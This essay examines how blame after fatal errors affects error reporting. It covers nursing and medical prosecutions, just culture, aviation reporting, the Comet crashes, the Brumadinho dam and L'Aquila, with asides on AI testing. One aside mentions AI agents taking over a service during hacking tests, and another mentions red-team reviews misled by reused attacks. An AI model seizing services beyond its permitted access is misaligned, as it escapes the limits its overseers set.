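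The state health department first decided that the complaint against Vaught needed no further action, then reopened it, according to the Tennessee Court of Appeals' *Radonda Vaught v. Tennessee Board of Nursing*. The nursing board revoked her licence in 2021. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge later sentenced her to three years of probation. She now presents her error as a cautionary tale, as Farmer (2026) reports in *Nurse convicted in patient’s death*.

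ISMP attributes the charges to outcome bias, because prosecutors would not have brought them if Murphey had lived. That is true almost by definition, since homicide requires a death. But in both cases an authority that knew about the death first decided to do nothing and later changed its mind, so something else, such as publicity or new information, probably mattered too.

ISMP also argues that Vaught was not reckless because she didn't realise she was taking a serious risk. The jury apparently agreed, since it rejected the more serious charge of reckless homicide. But criminal negligence covers people who fail to notice a serious risk they should have noticed. ISMP's point is therefore a better argument for changing the law than for saying the jury misapplied it.

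### Doctors' written reflections

British trainee doctors keep a portfolio in which they write about what went wrong in their work and what they learned. After Bawa-Garba's conviction, many believed prosecutors had used her reflections against her. Timms (2018), in *Williams review*, a paper for another health regulator, refers to the "alleged use" of her notes. The Medical Protection Society, which had supported her defence, said the notes were not part of the evidence before the jury.

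Some doctors still feared repercussions from their reflections. In *‘I feel many of my reflections are forced’*, a study of foreign-trained doctors training as GPs in Britain, one trainee wrote that "certain reflections should be edited" after the case. Trainees mentioned this fear less often than other complaints about reflection, such as its difficulty, but those who did felt strongly about it.

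*Factors Affecting Engagement With Portfolio-Based Reflection Among Internal Medicine Trainees* reports a survey in which 198 trainees (81.5%) wrote reflections, and 160 of them had written about a bad clinical outcome. So doctors did not generally stop writing about such cases. But the survey has no figures from before the conviction, and a count of reflections can't show how honest they are, since a trainee could write 20 careful entries and still leave out the one mistake that a lawyer might use.

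The government commissioned a review from the surgeon Norman Williams, who reported in June 2018. According to MDDUS's *Clear guidance needed on gross negligence manslaughter*, he wrote that investigations for gross negligence manslaughter in healthcare were unusual and prosecutions rarer. Doctors may therefore have overestimated their risk, as American radiologists overestimate their risk of being sued.

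Williams recommended that the GMC lose its power to demand doctors' reflections and its right to appeal against tribunal decisions. According to a summary by the law firm Capsticks, *Williams rapid policy review into gross negligence manslaughter makes 10 recommendations* (2018), he proposed no similar protection for reflections in negligence claims. The change would therefore do little to reassure a doctor who mainly feared being taken to court.

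### Nurses' error reports

Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues (2024), in *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*, interviewed eight nurses at one American hospital in the months after Vaught's conviction. All eight thought that publicity about errors might affect how promptly nurses reported them. Some said they would now wait for a written order instead of acting on a doctor's spoken instructions, even if this delayed care. Waiting is defensive practice if it protects the nurse more than the patient.

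A sample of eight volunteers can show what worried nurses, but not how common those worries were. A doctor in California told Fortune (2022) that "a sizeable percentage of nurses" had changed how they practised, but this was only his impression.

Nurses also feared reporting errors before the verdict. Dekeseredy and colleagues cite a Washington State survey, conducted after a nurse's suicide in 2011, in which close to a third of nurses hesitated to report errors because of how managers might react. In *Knowledge and Attitudes Regarding Medication Errors among Nurses*, a survey of 408 nurses in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, 53% agreed that they would rather not report a drug error than be blamed for it. Fear of a manager's blame may be enough to stop people from reporting errors, even without the threat of prosecution.

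However, the few available figures show an increase in reporting. Two large American hospital systems, Hackensack Meridian Health and Cleveland Clinic, told Becker's Hospital Review for *What's changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught's conviction?* that staff had reported more errors in the year after the verdict. But COVID-19 had eased, which gave staff more time to file reports. Hackensack had also simplified its reporting software and begun rewarding employees who reported problems before they caused much harm. Reports might have risen even faster without the conviction. Hospitals where reporting fell sharply would also have been less willing to talk to a trade magazine.

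A rise in error reports can mean that staff are being more honest or that they are making more errors. Reports also capture very few of the errors that occur. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* cites a study in which computer monitoring found 81 harmful drug events for each one that staff reported. At that rate, a hospital with 8,100 such events would receive 100 reports, and doubling them would still leave more than 97% of the events unreported.

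Clinicians said that they were afraid, and some said that they had changed how they worked, but the evidence doesn't show that they reported fewer of their errors. A convincing study would count errors independently, for example from patients' records, and check whether staff reported a smaller share of them after a conviction, but none of these studies did that.

### Just culture

Williams and the authors of a later review for the GMC both recommended a just culture, in which, as Farrell and colleagues (2020) describe it, staff can learn from mistakes without fear of retribution but are also encouraged to admit them. This isn't the same as never blaming anyone. The version that ISMP uses sorts conduct into three kinds:

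- Human error is a slip, such as picking up the wrong vial. Managers console the person and look for ways to make the slip less likely.
- At-risk behaviour is a choice whose danger the person doesn't see or wrongly thinks is justified, such as a shortcut that everyone on the ward takes. Managers coach the person and remove the reasons for the shortcut.
- Reckless behaviour is a conscious decision to take a serious and unjustifiable risk. Managers discipline the person.

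The category does not depend on the outcome, so a reckless nurse faces discipline and a careful one does not, whether or not the patient survives.

An investigator can separate acceptable conduct from blameworthy conduct with the substitution test, which the psychologist James Reason popularised in the 1990s. The investigator asks whether an equally qualified person, with the same information and under the same conditions, would have done the same. If so, blaming the individual achieves little. Reason suggested putting the question to the individual's peers.

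For Vaught, the answer depends on which of her actions the investigator considers.

| What Vaught did | Likely category | Would her peers have done the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Used the override | At-risk behaviour | Probably, since nurses there often did |
| Chose vecuronium from the search results | Human error | Some had, at other hospitals |
| Did not check the name on the vial | Human error or at-risk behaviour | Most would have checked |
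| Left the patient unmonitored | At-risk behaviour | Unclear, since a colleague had said monitoring was unnecessary |

ISMP concludes that in a just culture, the hospital would have consoled Vaught for the error and coached her about the risky choices. That seems a little lenient for failing to check the name of an injectable drug. The hospital could reasonably have supervised her closely until it was satisfied that she always checked. But nothing in the table amounts to recklessness.

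The test works badly for rare slips if an investigator applies it literally. Suppose a careful nurse takes the wrong drug once in 100,000 attempts. Nearly every peer would have chosen correctly in the same situation, so the investigator would blame every careful nurse who slipped. It is fairer to ask whether peers would have been about as likely to make the mistake. The tribunal did this when it compared Bawa-Garba's chance of a sudden lapse with that of other competent doctors.

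The test can also be too lenient when a whole profession shares a bad habit. Many competent testers gave AI agents open internet access before July 2026, so a tester who did the same would have passed. That is a good reason not to single out the tester, but the habit was still dangerous. The peers should also answer before they learn how the case ended, as in any blinded review.

### Protected reports

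People will report more freely if the report can't be used to punish them, and aviation has the best-known scheme of this kind. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, DC, and all 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same misunderstanding about their approach six weeks earlier and had told their company, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to hear about such near misses. Since pilots were unlikely to confess to the agency that could suspend them, it arranged for NASA to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 and works as follows:

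1. A pilot, air traffic controller or other aviation worker sends NASA a report, with their name on a detachable strip.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the person with questions.
3. NASA removes the identifying details and returns the strip, which proves that the person filed a report.
4. NASA adds the anonymous report to a public database and alerts the industry to urgent hazards.

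The FAA can still investigate and record a violation it learns about from a source other than a report to NASA. But it waives the fine or suspension if the person reported the violation to NASA within 10 days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA has not found them in violation during the previous five years. The waiver doesn't apply to crimes, accidents or conduct that shows a lack of competence. NASA passes reports about crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

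People can easily overlook these exclusions when they hold up aviation as a model for hospitals. A similar medical scheme would have protected a nurse who took out vecuronium, noticed the label and put it back, but not Bawa-Garba or Vaught, because their patients died.

In medicine, a 2005 federal law lets American hospitals send error analyses to approved safety organisations, and courts usually can't obtain those analyses. Patients' medical records stay available as evidence, and a judge can allow a protected analysis to be used in a criminal case under narrow conditions. According to Dekeseredy and colleagues, Kentucky went further in 2024 by giving health workers immunity from prosecution for harm they cause through their work, with exceptions such as wilful or malicious acts. Unlike the aviation waiver, this immunity can cover fatal mistakes.

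Such laws would have helped Vaught mainly by keeping her own words out of court. ISMP complains that prosecutors repeatedly used her admissions against her. They could still have used the cabinet's log, which recorded the drug she took. But only Vaught could explain why she had taken it, and a hospital needs that explanation most to prevent another error.

### Bad practice and the victims

The main objection is that these schemes can protect people who shouldn't be treating patients and leave families without an answer. Some nurses supported Vaught's conviction, including Scott Shelp, who said "we cannot defend the indefensible", according to The Hospitalist's *Why nurses are raging and quitting after the RaDonda Vaught verdict*. Pharmacy Times (2026) makes a related argument, that compulsory reporting keeps failures from being hidden from the public.

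Vanderbilt's conduct shows why people worry that the public may not find out about a hospital's mistake, even when the hospital learns from it. The hospital analysed the error internally and removed vecuronium from the override list, but it did not tell the state. The medical examiner's office heard only that there might have been a medication error, and the death certificate attributed Murphey's death to the bleeding in her brain.

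Defenders can reply that protection should cover what staff tell safety investigators, not the facts of the case. A family can still learn which drug killed their relative, receive compensation and see the medical record. The exclusions for crimes and incompetence are also meant to catch the worst offenders. And a trial may not tell families everything. The jury that convicted Bawa-Garba never saw the hospital trust's report, and ISMP says the jury in Vaught's case allegedly could not hear about similar errors at Vanderbilt.

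These replies are mostly convincing, but they leave two difficulties. First, someone has to decide whether an act was a slip or reckless, and a hospital has reasons to get this wrong. It may call careless work a system failure to avoid a scandal, or blame one nurse to avoid fixing its drug cabinets, so somebody independent should decide. Second, anonymity can hide a pattern. If a pilot makes the same mistake ten times and files ten reports with NASA, nobody reading the database could tell that they came from one person. Employers and regulators therefore still need their own ways of finding incompetent people.

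Explaining the system doesn't satisfy every family either. Some relatives want the person who made the mistake to lose their job, and a hospital with a just culture will sometimes refuse. It can offer them a full account and an apology, but it has to accept that some will think this isn't enough.

### Whether protected reporting makes people safer

The evidence that protection increases reporting is fairly good. In 2001, Denmark passed a law that gave air traffic controllers who reported incidents confidentiality and protection from punishment. The Global Aviation Information Network, a safety group from industry and government, wrote in 2004 that Danish air traffic control received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The law also made reporting compulsory, so protection can't explain the whole increase. Reports of aircraft coming too close together, which controllers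 had already been filing, rose much less, from about 15 to between 40 and 50.

It is harder to show that more reporting reduces accidents. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, so the effect of NASA's reporting scheme is hard to isolate. In medicine, *Nurses' adverse event reporting attitudes and related factors*, a study from China, cites research in which harmful events fell significantly after hospitals stopped punishing people for reporting them. Hospitals that make this change often make others at the same time, so the fall may have had several causes.

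The vecuronium error shows how reports can help and why they may not. ISMP had received reports of the same mistake before Murphey died and had published advice, but it could not make hospitals follow the advice. In 2020 the cabinet maker Omnicell added a feature that requires nurses to type the first five letters of a drug's name when they use an override. A nurse who typed "VERSE" would not be offered vecuronium. A rival, BD, made five letters standard on its machines in 2022, but a year later hospitals with Omnicell cabinets still had to switch the feature on themselves.

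## Two engineering approvals: the Comet airliner and the Brumadinho dam

Bawa-Garba and Vaught made their mistakes within a single shift, and the inquiries relied heavily on what people remembered of it. Engineers usually take months or years to approve a structure, and leave behind calculations, test logs and letters. These papers can show whether the people who approved the structure believed it was safe.

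British authorities certified the Comet, the first jet airliner to carry passengers, in 1952. Its maker had tested the cabin well beyond what the rules required. Two Comets crashed in 1954, killing 56 people. In 2018, engineers from the German testing company TÜV SÜD declared a Brazilian mining dam stable, although the safety margin they calculated was below the usual standard. The dam collapsed four months after their last declaration, killing 270 people.

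### The Comet's pressure tests

The Comet cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of its day. At that height passengers need a pressurised cabin, and the air inside pushes outward on the cabin's skin. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), written by the judge Lord Cohen, the pressure inside exceeded the pressure outside by up to 8.25 pounds per square inch. That difference was about 50% greater than in other aircraft.

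Every flight loaded the skin once and then released it. Metal that can carry a heavy steady load may still break under a lighter one applied enough times, because small cracks form and spread. Engineers call this fatigue. Metal survives fewer repetitions when the stress is higher.

British rules required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without permanent damage, and to be designed for twice its working pressure. De Havilland, the Comet's maker, designed the cabin for two and a half times its working pressure and tested two large sections to twice that working pressure. The company believed that a cabin that survived this test undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service. Other experts agreed, as did the Air Registration Board, which advised the government on airworthiness certificates.

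They were wrong, but Cohen found that until about mid-1952 nobody had realised that pressure cabins needed separate precautions against fatigue. Engineers were already worried about wings, because rough air had broken some unexpectedly early. De Havilland and the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's research centre at Farnborough, had tested the Comet's wings for fatigue.

Once the danger to cabins was being discussed, De Havilland went back and tested for it. From July 1953 it pressurised the front test section about 16,000 times, on top of some 2,000 earlier cycles. The skin cracked at the corner of a window after about 18,000 cycles in total. The company expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights in its life, and none had yet made more than about 800.

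### Why the test section outlasted the aircraft

After the crashes, investigators at Farnborough put a complete Comet, Yoke Uncle, in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate flights. The cabin failed far sooner than the section de Havilland had tested.

| Cabin | Highest pressure it had been through | Pressurised flights or test cycles at the end |
|---|---|---|
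| De Havilland's test section | 2 times working pressure | about 18,000 |
| Yoke Uncle, in the Farnborough tank | 1⅓ times | 3,060 |
| Yoke Peter, lost near Elba | 1⅓ times | 1,290 |
| Yoke Yoke, lost near Naples | 1⅓ times | 900 |

The main difference seems to have been the double-pressure test itself. Farnborough estimated that the stress at the edge of a window corner was about 43,000 pounds per square inch at working pressure. The metal's breaking strength was about 65,000. De Havilland objected that double pressure would then have produced 86,000 and torn its test section apart, yet the section had survived. Cohen's technical advisers explained this by the way aluminium alloy stretches before it breaks:

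1. As the pressure approached double, the metal at the window corners passed its elastic limit and stretched permanently. Most of the skin did not.
2. When the engineers let the pressure down, the surrounding metal sprang back to its old size and squeezed the stretched patches.
3. The next time the cabin reached working pressure, the load first had to undo that squeeze, so the highest stress at the corners was well below that in a new cabin.

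A test meant to prove the section's strength had therefore made it more resistant to fatigue than the aircraft that carried passengers. Cohen called this at least a partial explanation. The section also had a stiff bulkhead close to the windows and lacked some of a real cabin's openings, which may have changed the stresses.

De Havilland's chief structural engineer, R. H. T. Harper, told the inquiry he had known that earlier overloading might lengthen a specimen's life. This is the most awkward fact for the company, because it could have built a new section but chose to reuse the old one. Harper replied that the margin was so large that the effect didn't matter yet.

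Harper could reasonably conclude that the fleet was safe for the time being, but not that every Comet would last 10,000 flights. The lives of nominally identical cabins can vary by a factor of nine or more when the stress is high. If de Havilland had happened to test the strongest cabin in such a range, the weakest would have failed at about 18,000 / 9 = 2,000 flights, still two and a half times what any Comet had flown. In June 1953 the Air Registration Board had proposed repeated tests above working pressure, partly to allow for this variation, but de Havilland's cycles were only at or just over working pressure. Cohen judged Harper's conclusion reasonable given what engineers then knew.

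AI reviewers can be misled in the same way. If a developer has already trained a model to resist a particular set of attacks, a reviewer who reuses those attacks will get a reassuring result that is little evidence of how the model handles new ones. The reviewer needs to know how the model was trained before the test, just as the investigators at Farnborough needed to know the history of de Havilland's test section.

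### The decision to fly again

Yoke Peter broke up near Elba on 10 January 1954 with 35 people on board. British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), the state airline, stopped its Comet passenger flights at once. A committee from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board then looked for anything that could have caused the crash.

The committee considered fire, vibration of the control surfaces, faults in the controls, gusts, fatigue and a burst cabin as possible causes, and thought fire the most likely. Its work on fatigue concentrated on the wings, because cracks had just appeared in a test wing at Farnborough. De Havilland's designers still believed the 18,000 cycles had settled any doubt about the cabin. BOAC made dozens of changes to the aircraft, including adding steel plates around parts of the engines in case a turbine blade broke, although no blade on that type of engine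 was known to have failed.

The minister for civil aviation asked two bodies for advice. The Air Registration Board supported a return to service once the changes were complete. The Air Safety Board wrote on 5 March that "no cause has yet been found" that would satisfactorily account for the disaster. It also admitted that an earlier Comet crash near Calcutta, which investigators had blamed on a storm, might have had the same unknown cause. But it saw "no justification for imposing special restrictions", and flights resumed on 23 March. (Lord Brabazon chaired the first board and sat on the second, so the minister's advisers were less independent of each other than they looked.)

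Sixteen days later, Yoke Yoke crashed near Naples, killing 21 people. Like Yoke Peter, it was climbing after takeoff from Rome, and it had been in the air for about as long.

The people who approved the Comet in 1952 had no crash to explain, but those who approved its return to service in 1954 knew that one had broken up on a routine climb in good weather, that nobody could explain why, and that the navy was still recovering wreckage from the sea. The engines reached de Havilland two days before flights resumed, and the front of the cabin reached Farnborough three weeks after they resumed.

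Cohen blamed nobody for this decision either. Only one Comet accident lacked an explanation at the time, and neither Britain nor other countries routinely grounded a whole type after one unexplained crash. Experts had dealt with every danger they could think of. In March, nobody had expected the navy to recover as much as it did.

This defence passes a version of the substitution test, since other authorities would probably have done the same. But fixing every suspected cause makes an aircraft safe only if the actual cause is among them, and the experts had ruled out the cabin itself because of a single test specimen. BOAC also had options between normal service and grounding the aircraft. It could have flown without passengers for some months, or flown lower, where the cabin would have needed less pressure. Such limits were sensible while the cause was unknown, whether or not anyone suspected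 fatigue.

So the return to service is harder to defend than the certification, and would be even if Yoke Yoke had landed safely in Cairo. It still looks like an honest error. The Air Safety Board stated in writing that it did not know the cause, and BOAC suspended Comet passenger flights for ten weeks to look for one. By comparison, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July 2026 a day after repairing the service its agents had taken over.

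Investigators could have run the tank test that revealed the fault in January, since Farnborough's director, Sir Arnold Hall, ordered it on 18 April and had it running by early June. But Hall's team turned to the cabin mainly because the two crashes were so alike, and in January there had been only one.

### Cohen's findings on blame, and the new tests

Cohen concluded that metal fatigue had burst Yoke Peter's cabin and that no one's negligence had caused the accident. He found that de Havilland had followed what was then good engineering practice and couldn't be blamed for underestimating the stress at the window corners or for trusting its double-pressure test. Too little of Yoke Yoke could be salvaged to establish why it crashed, though Cohen thought the same cause at least possible.

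He did record one clear fault. During a check at London in early April, inspectors had refitted a panel on Yoke Yoke's wing with some of its bolts missing and the rest loose. An engineer in Rome found the bolts lying in the wing and put them back. The inspectors faced disciplinary action, although the fault had nothing to do with the crash. No individual faced consequences for the reasonable approval that preceded 56 deaths. This is how a just culture is supposed to work, although safety experts popularised the term only decades later.

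The inquiry may itself have been biased towards leniency. Jet airliners mattered a great deal to British industry, and in his covering letter Cohen looked forward to a redesigned Comet that would fly again with "benefit to the nation". But the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation published the stress estimates, the test history and the advice to the minister along with his verdict, so readers can check his reasoning and use his own evidence to disagree with him, for example about the return to service.

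The crashes changed how engineers tested cabins. The Air Registration Board said it would require at least two airframes of each new type, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests. De Havilland promised thicker skin and redesigned windows. Cohen also recommended much wider use of strain gauges, which measure how far metal stretches, so that designers would rely less on calculated averages. From 1956, an engineer who reused an overloaded specimen would have had no excuse, because a rule quoted in Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* required fatigue tests to use a complete cabin "which has not been used previously for strength test work".

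### What TÜV SÜD declared about Dam I

Mines produce tailings, a wet waste of crushed rock, and often store them behind a dam made partly of the same material. The mining company Vale owned Dam I, near the town of Brumadinho. Vale and the mine's previous owner had built it in ten stages over 37 years using the upstream method, in which each new stage rests partly on the tailings already behind the dam. This method is cheap, but it leaves the upper part of the dam standing on soft ground. Vale stopped adding tailings in 2016.

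Brazilian mine owners regularly had to send the regulator a stability declaration, in which an engineer certified that a dam was safe. A mine without one could lose the right to operate. TÜV SÜD signed declarations for Dam I in June and September 2018.

Engineers summarise a slope's stability as a safety factor:

safety factor = strength of the material / strength needed to hold the slope up.

A slope with a factor of safety of 1.0 is on the point of failing. The calculated factor depends on the strength assumed for the tailings. Wet tailings are much weaker if something disturbs them faster than the water between the grains can drain away. The water then takes the load, the grains slip past one another, and the ground can flow like a liquid. For this undrained case, TÜV SÜD calculated a factor of 1.09, below the minimum of 1.3 that specialists advising Vale had recommended.

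With a factor of safety of 1.3, the slope would hold until the tailings were about 23% weaker than the engineers had estimated. At 1.09, the allowance was only about 8%, in a material whose strength varies from one metre to the next.

### What the engineers wrote to each other

Brazilian investigators obtained internal TÜV SÜD emails. In May 2018, before the calculation was finished, one of the company's engineers told colleagues that the dam looked certain to fall short of 1.3. He wrote that, strictly speaking, they could not sign the declaration, and that not signing would halt the mine. He expected Vale to push them "against the wall" and ask whether they would sign anyway. The next month they accepted a lower minimum and signed.

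After his arrest, an engineer told police that a Vale manager had asked him directly whether TÜV SÜD was going to sign. He said he took this as pressure, with the contract at stake, and agreed on the understanding that Vale would make improvements.

TÜV SÜD has maintained that its declarations were lawful and met the standards of the time. Its legal claim has some merit, because Brazilian rules had not yet fixed a minimum for the undrained case and left it to engineers' judgement. But the engineers had already judged that the dam needed a figure of 1.3, and they changed the figure when the dam didn't reach it. Promised improvements also could not make the dam stable on the day of signature. Vale had begun drilling drains to lower the water inside the dam, but gave up after an incident with the fifteenth.

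Vale's conduct may have been worse. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022), which regulates companies that sell shares to American investors, charged Vale with manipulating safety audits and obtaining fraudulent stability certificates from 2016 onwards. The SEC also alleged that Vale made eight deceptive declarations and suppressed the findings of experts it had hired. Vale (2022) denied the allegations and settled in March 2023 for $55.9 million (NYU Law), so the case never went to trial. Brazil's mining regulator separately concluded that Vale had withheld information that could have prevented the disaster, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Several factors led to fatal Brazil dam collapse, reports expert panel*.

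### A collapse without warning

On 25 January 2019, the face of the dam collapsed in less than ten seconds. Within five minutes, 9.7 million cubic metres of tailings, about three-quarters of what the dam held, had poured out.

Vale commissioned a technical investigation from four outside engineers. *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure* (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, 2019) found "no apparent signs of distress prior to failure". Radar, survey markers and instruments inside the dam had shown nothing significant, and drone footage of the surface from a week before the failure had shown no problem. Satellite images examined afterwards showed movement of less than 36 millimetres a year, consistent with ordinary settling.

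That finding doesn't establish that the collapse was unforeseeable, though someone defending the declaration could cite it to argue so. Nobody could have predicted the day, but Robertson and colleagues also describe the dam as only marginally stable. It was steep and full of water, and its tailings were loose and liable to lose their strength suddenly. Field tests had already shown much of this before the collapse. The panel concluded that slow internal movement, together with some loss of strength after heavy rain, was enough to bring the dam down.

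A safety factor is supposed to cover small, unpredictable disturbances of this kind. TÜV SÜD's engineers could tell from their own figure that a small disturbance could cause a collapse, even without foreseeing the specific trigger. A competent engineer with that figure would have treated collapse as a real risk, and the May email suggests that one did. The declaration would therefore have been just as wrong if the dam had not collapsed.

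### The legal position in late 2026

Nearly a year after the collapse, Brazilian prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, as CIM Magazine's *An unhappy anniversary* reports. Eleven were current or former Vale employees, including its former chief executive, and five worked for TÜV SÜD.

The case has moved slowly. The former chief executive had left it for a time, but in June 2026 he became a defendant again, accused of aggravated homicide and environmental crimes (Estado de Minas, *Ex-presidente da Vale volta a ser réu em ações pelo desastre*, 2026). Twelve days later, *Brumadinho* (Costa, 2026) reported that Brazil's Superior Court of Justice was considering requests that could void the criminal proceedings altogether.

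There is also a legal action in Germany, which almost 1,200 people had backed by 2022, according to The Brazilian Report. On 1 December, Nascimento (2026) reported in *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos* that the engineers who certified the dam were to give evidence in Munich, which could clarify TÜV SÜD's role.

Cohen reported less than 13 months after the first Comet crash, but lawyers were still disputing whether the Brumadinho homicide case was valid more than seven years after the dam collapsed. A criminal trial is a poor way for other engineers to learn quickly what went wrong, because prosecutors have to prove each person's guilt and defendants have good reason to say little. The calculation and the emails are enough to judge whether the engineers should have signed, which is a separate question from whether they committed homicide.

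### The dams that lost their declarations

Other auditors became much less willing to sign. Two weeks after the collapse, a consultancy refused to certify Vale's Sul Superior dam, and the authorities moved about 500 people out of its path. By early April 2019, Brazil's National Mining Agency had ordered 56 dams, about one in eight of those under its safety rules, to stop operating because they had no valid declaration of stability. After the next round of declarations, in the autumn, the number was 54.

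These totals overstate the number of refusals because they include dams whose owners submitted nothing. They also don't show why an auditor refused, and at least three things had changed at once.

Auditors deciding whether to sign off on dams that spring had good reason to be afraid. They knew that police had arrested two of TÜV SÜD's engineers four days after the collapse. An auditor risked prison by signing if the dam later failed, but would lose a fee at most by refusing.

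The rules had also become stricter. In 2019 the agency set a minimum safety factor of 1.3 for the undrained case. A dam with a factor of 1.2 could therefore have passed review in September 2018 and failed it a year later, even if the measurements were the same and the reviewers were no more cautious.

Finally, auditors had learned from Brumadinho that an old upstream dam could liquefy even when its instruments showed no warning signs, which was a sound reason to re-examine similar dams. Vale said its auditors had gone back over existing data and adopted more conservative assumptions about the strength of the material. This suggests that they reinterpreted old evidence more than they found new evidence. Either fear or good sense would lead an auditor to do this.

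The rule change probably explains a good share of the refusals, since it applied to every auditor. Fear may well explain some of the rest. The total stayed steady into autumn, when a brief panic should have faded, but this is little evidence against fear because auditors still faced the same danger of prosecution. To separate the causes, someone would have to compare each dam's safety factor before and after January 2019. If the factor was below 1.3 all along, the old declaration was the mistake, but if the auditor refused despite a factor comfortably above that, fear is the likelier explanation.

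Even a refusal out of fear isn't necessarily defensive practice. If the dam was dangerous, the refusal protected the people below it as well as the auditor. Refusing to approve sound dams does harm, because families leave their homes needlessly and the regulator can no longer tell from a missing declaration which dams need urgent work.

### Papers that separate the two kinds of approval

The working papers would have helped an outsider tell the cases apart, but the Comet's certificate and Dam I's declaration would not, since each stated only that an engineer's requirements had been met.

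The most useful evidence is the calculation or test result and the standard it had to meet, both dated. De Havilland exceeded a published rule. TÜV SÜD's engineers recorded a minimum safety factor of 1.3, calculated 1.09, and then accepted a lower minimum. A low result alone might reflect an honest difference over method, but lowering the standard after getting the result is much harder to explain innocently.

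Correspondence between the reviewer and the client shows what each side wanted and whether the reviewer believed the conclusion, but it is easy to misread. Engineers often complain about clients, and someone who knows that 270 people died will find a suspicious line in almost anyone's email. People who expect an investigation may also call instead of writing. So an absence of damaging emails proves little, and one anxious message isn't enough to blame anyone unless the figures support it, as they did at TÜV SÜD.

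An outsider should also ask who the earlier reviewers were and why they stopped. If a client has replaced a consultant who reached an unwelcome result, the final approval is weaker evidence than it appears, even if the last reviewer acted in good faith and didn't know about the replacement.

For the Comet, the test section's history would have mattered most. The only clue to de Havilland's error was a log showing that the section had twice been pressurized to double its working pressure, and only an expert could see what that meant. Emails would not have exposed the error, because nobody at the company was hiding a doubt.

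AI reviewers produce similar records, though outsiders rarely see them. Before testing, a reviewer could still write down what result would count as a failure and give the note to someone the developer doesn't control. That person could then tell if the standard later changed, even if nothing had gone wrong.

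## The L'Aquila earthquake trial

Unlike De Havilland and TÜV SÜD, which left records of what their engineers had concluded, the earthquake experts who met in L'Aquila, Italy, on 31 March 2009 published nothing. Residents heard the experts' supposed view from an official who had told the press before the meeting began that there was no danger. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people. A court convicted the official and six experts of manslaughter.

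The prosecutor accused the defendants of assessing the risk carelessly and reassuring people who might otherwise have left their homes. Many scientists believed instead that Italy was punishing seismologists for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody knows how to do. Higher courts eventually cleared the six experts but not the official.

### The odds in March 2009

Small earthquakes had been shaking L'Aquila for months. Seismologists call this a swarm if no large earthquake stands out from the rest. After the disaster, Italy set up an international commission, which published its report as *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011). The report distinguishes a prediction, which states that an earthquake will or will not happen in a given place and period, from a forecast, which gives a probability. The commission found no reliable way to make short-term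 predictions. It also noted that a tremor becomes a "foreshock" only once a bigger earthquake has followed it, so in March nobody could have known that L'Aquila was having foreshocks.

Forecasts were possible, at least roughly. *At Fault?* (Hall, 2011) cites a 1988 study of three other Italian areas, which found that about 2% of medium-sized shocks in swarms were followed by a major earthquake within several days. *How to forecast an earthquake* (Cartlidge) describes a lower estimate for L'Aquila itself, which the seismologists Warner Marzocchi and Anna Maria Lombardi made a few months after the disaster using a statistical model of how earthquakes trigger one another. They calculated that, in the hours before the earthquake, the odds of a powerful tremor within 10 kilometres of the city in the next three days were about 1 in 1,000, compared with long-term odds of 1 in 200,000.

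The swarm had therefore made a large earthquake about 200 times as likely as usual, but still very unlikely. The two estimates differ by a factor of 20, which gives some idea of how uncertain such figures are. On 31 March, the experts also had no established forecasting procedure and couldn't know about the tremors of the next five days.

A rough calculation shows why nobody proposed emptying the city. The earthquake drove about 65,000 people from their homes. Evacuating that many people for three days would mean 195,000 person-days away from home. If the odds of the earthquake were 1 in 1,000 and the evacuation would have prevented all 309 deaths, it would save 0.31 lives on average, or one life for every 630,000 person-days. If the odds were 2%, the figure would be about 32,000 person-days, and the decision would be much less clear-cut. *Are short-term evacuations warranted?* (van Stiphout,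 Wiemer and Marzocchi, 2010) presented a proper cost-benefit analysis and found that evacuation was rarely worthwhile. It suggested concentrating on the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil.

Less disruptive precautions need much less justification. Families in L'Aquila had traditionally gone outside after a strong tremor and spent the night in a square or a car. Doing this once means losing a night's sleep, so it can be sensible even when a large earthquake is unlikely.

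Experts in California had faced a similar question a week earlier, when a magnitude-4.8 tremor struck near the San Andreas fault. They conferred within hours and told the state's emergency managers that the chance of a major earthquake had risen to between 1% and 5% over the next several days. No major earthquake followed. California posts formal alerts only when the three-day probability reaches 1%. L'Aquila would have qualified with a probability of 2% but not 1 in 1,000. Competent peers might therefore have issued no alert for L'Aquila, but they would hardly have announced that there was no danger in one of the most seismically hazardous parts of Italy.

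### The meeting and the interview

A local technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, had been frightening people with earthquake predictions based on radon gas, at least two of which were false alarms. On 30 March a magnitude-4.1 tremor, the strongest so far, shook the city. Guido Bertolaso, head of Italy's Department of Civil Protection, summoned the Major Risks Commission, which advises the government on natural hazards. The commission normally met privately in Rome, but this time it met in L'Aquila with local officials present.

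*Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, 2013) quotes a wiretapped call in which Bertolaso told a local official that the meeting was "more of a media operation" and that "we want to reassure the public". Bertolaso also said the experts would say that a hundred magnitude-4 tremors were better than silence, because they released energy and there would never be a damaging one.

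This theory is wrong, and simple arithmetic could have shown that at the time. Each additional unit of magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 releases about 2,800 times as much as one of magnitude 4. A hundred magnitude-4 tremors would release less than 4% of the energy of the L'Aquila earthquake.

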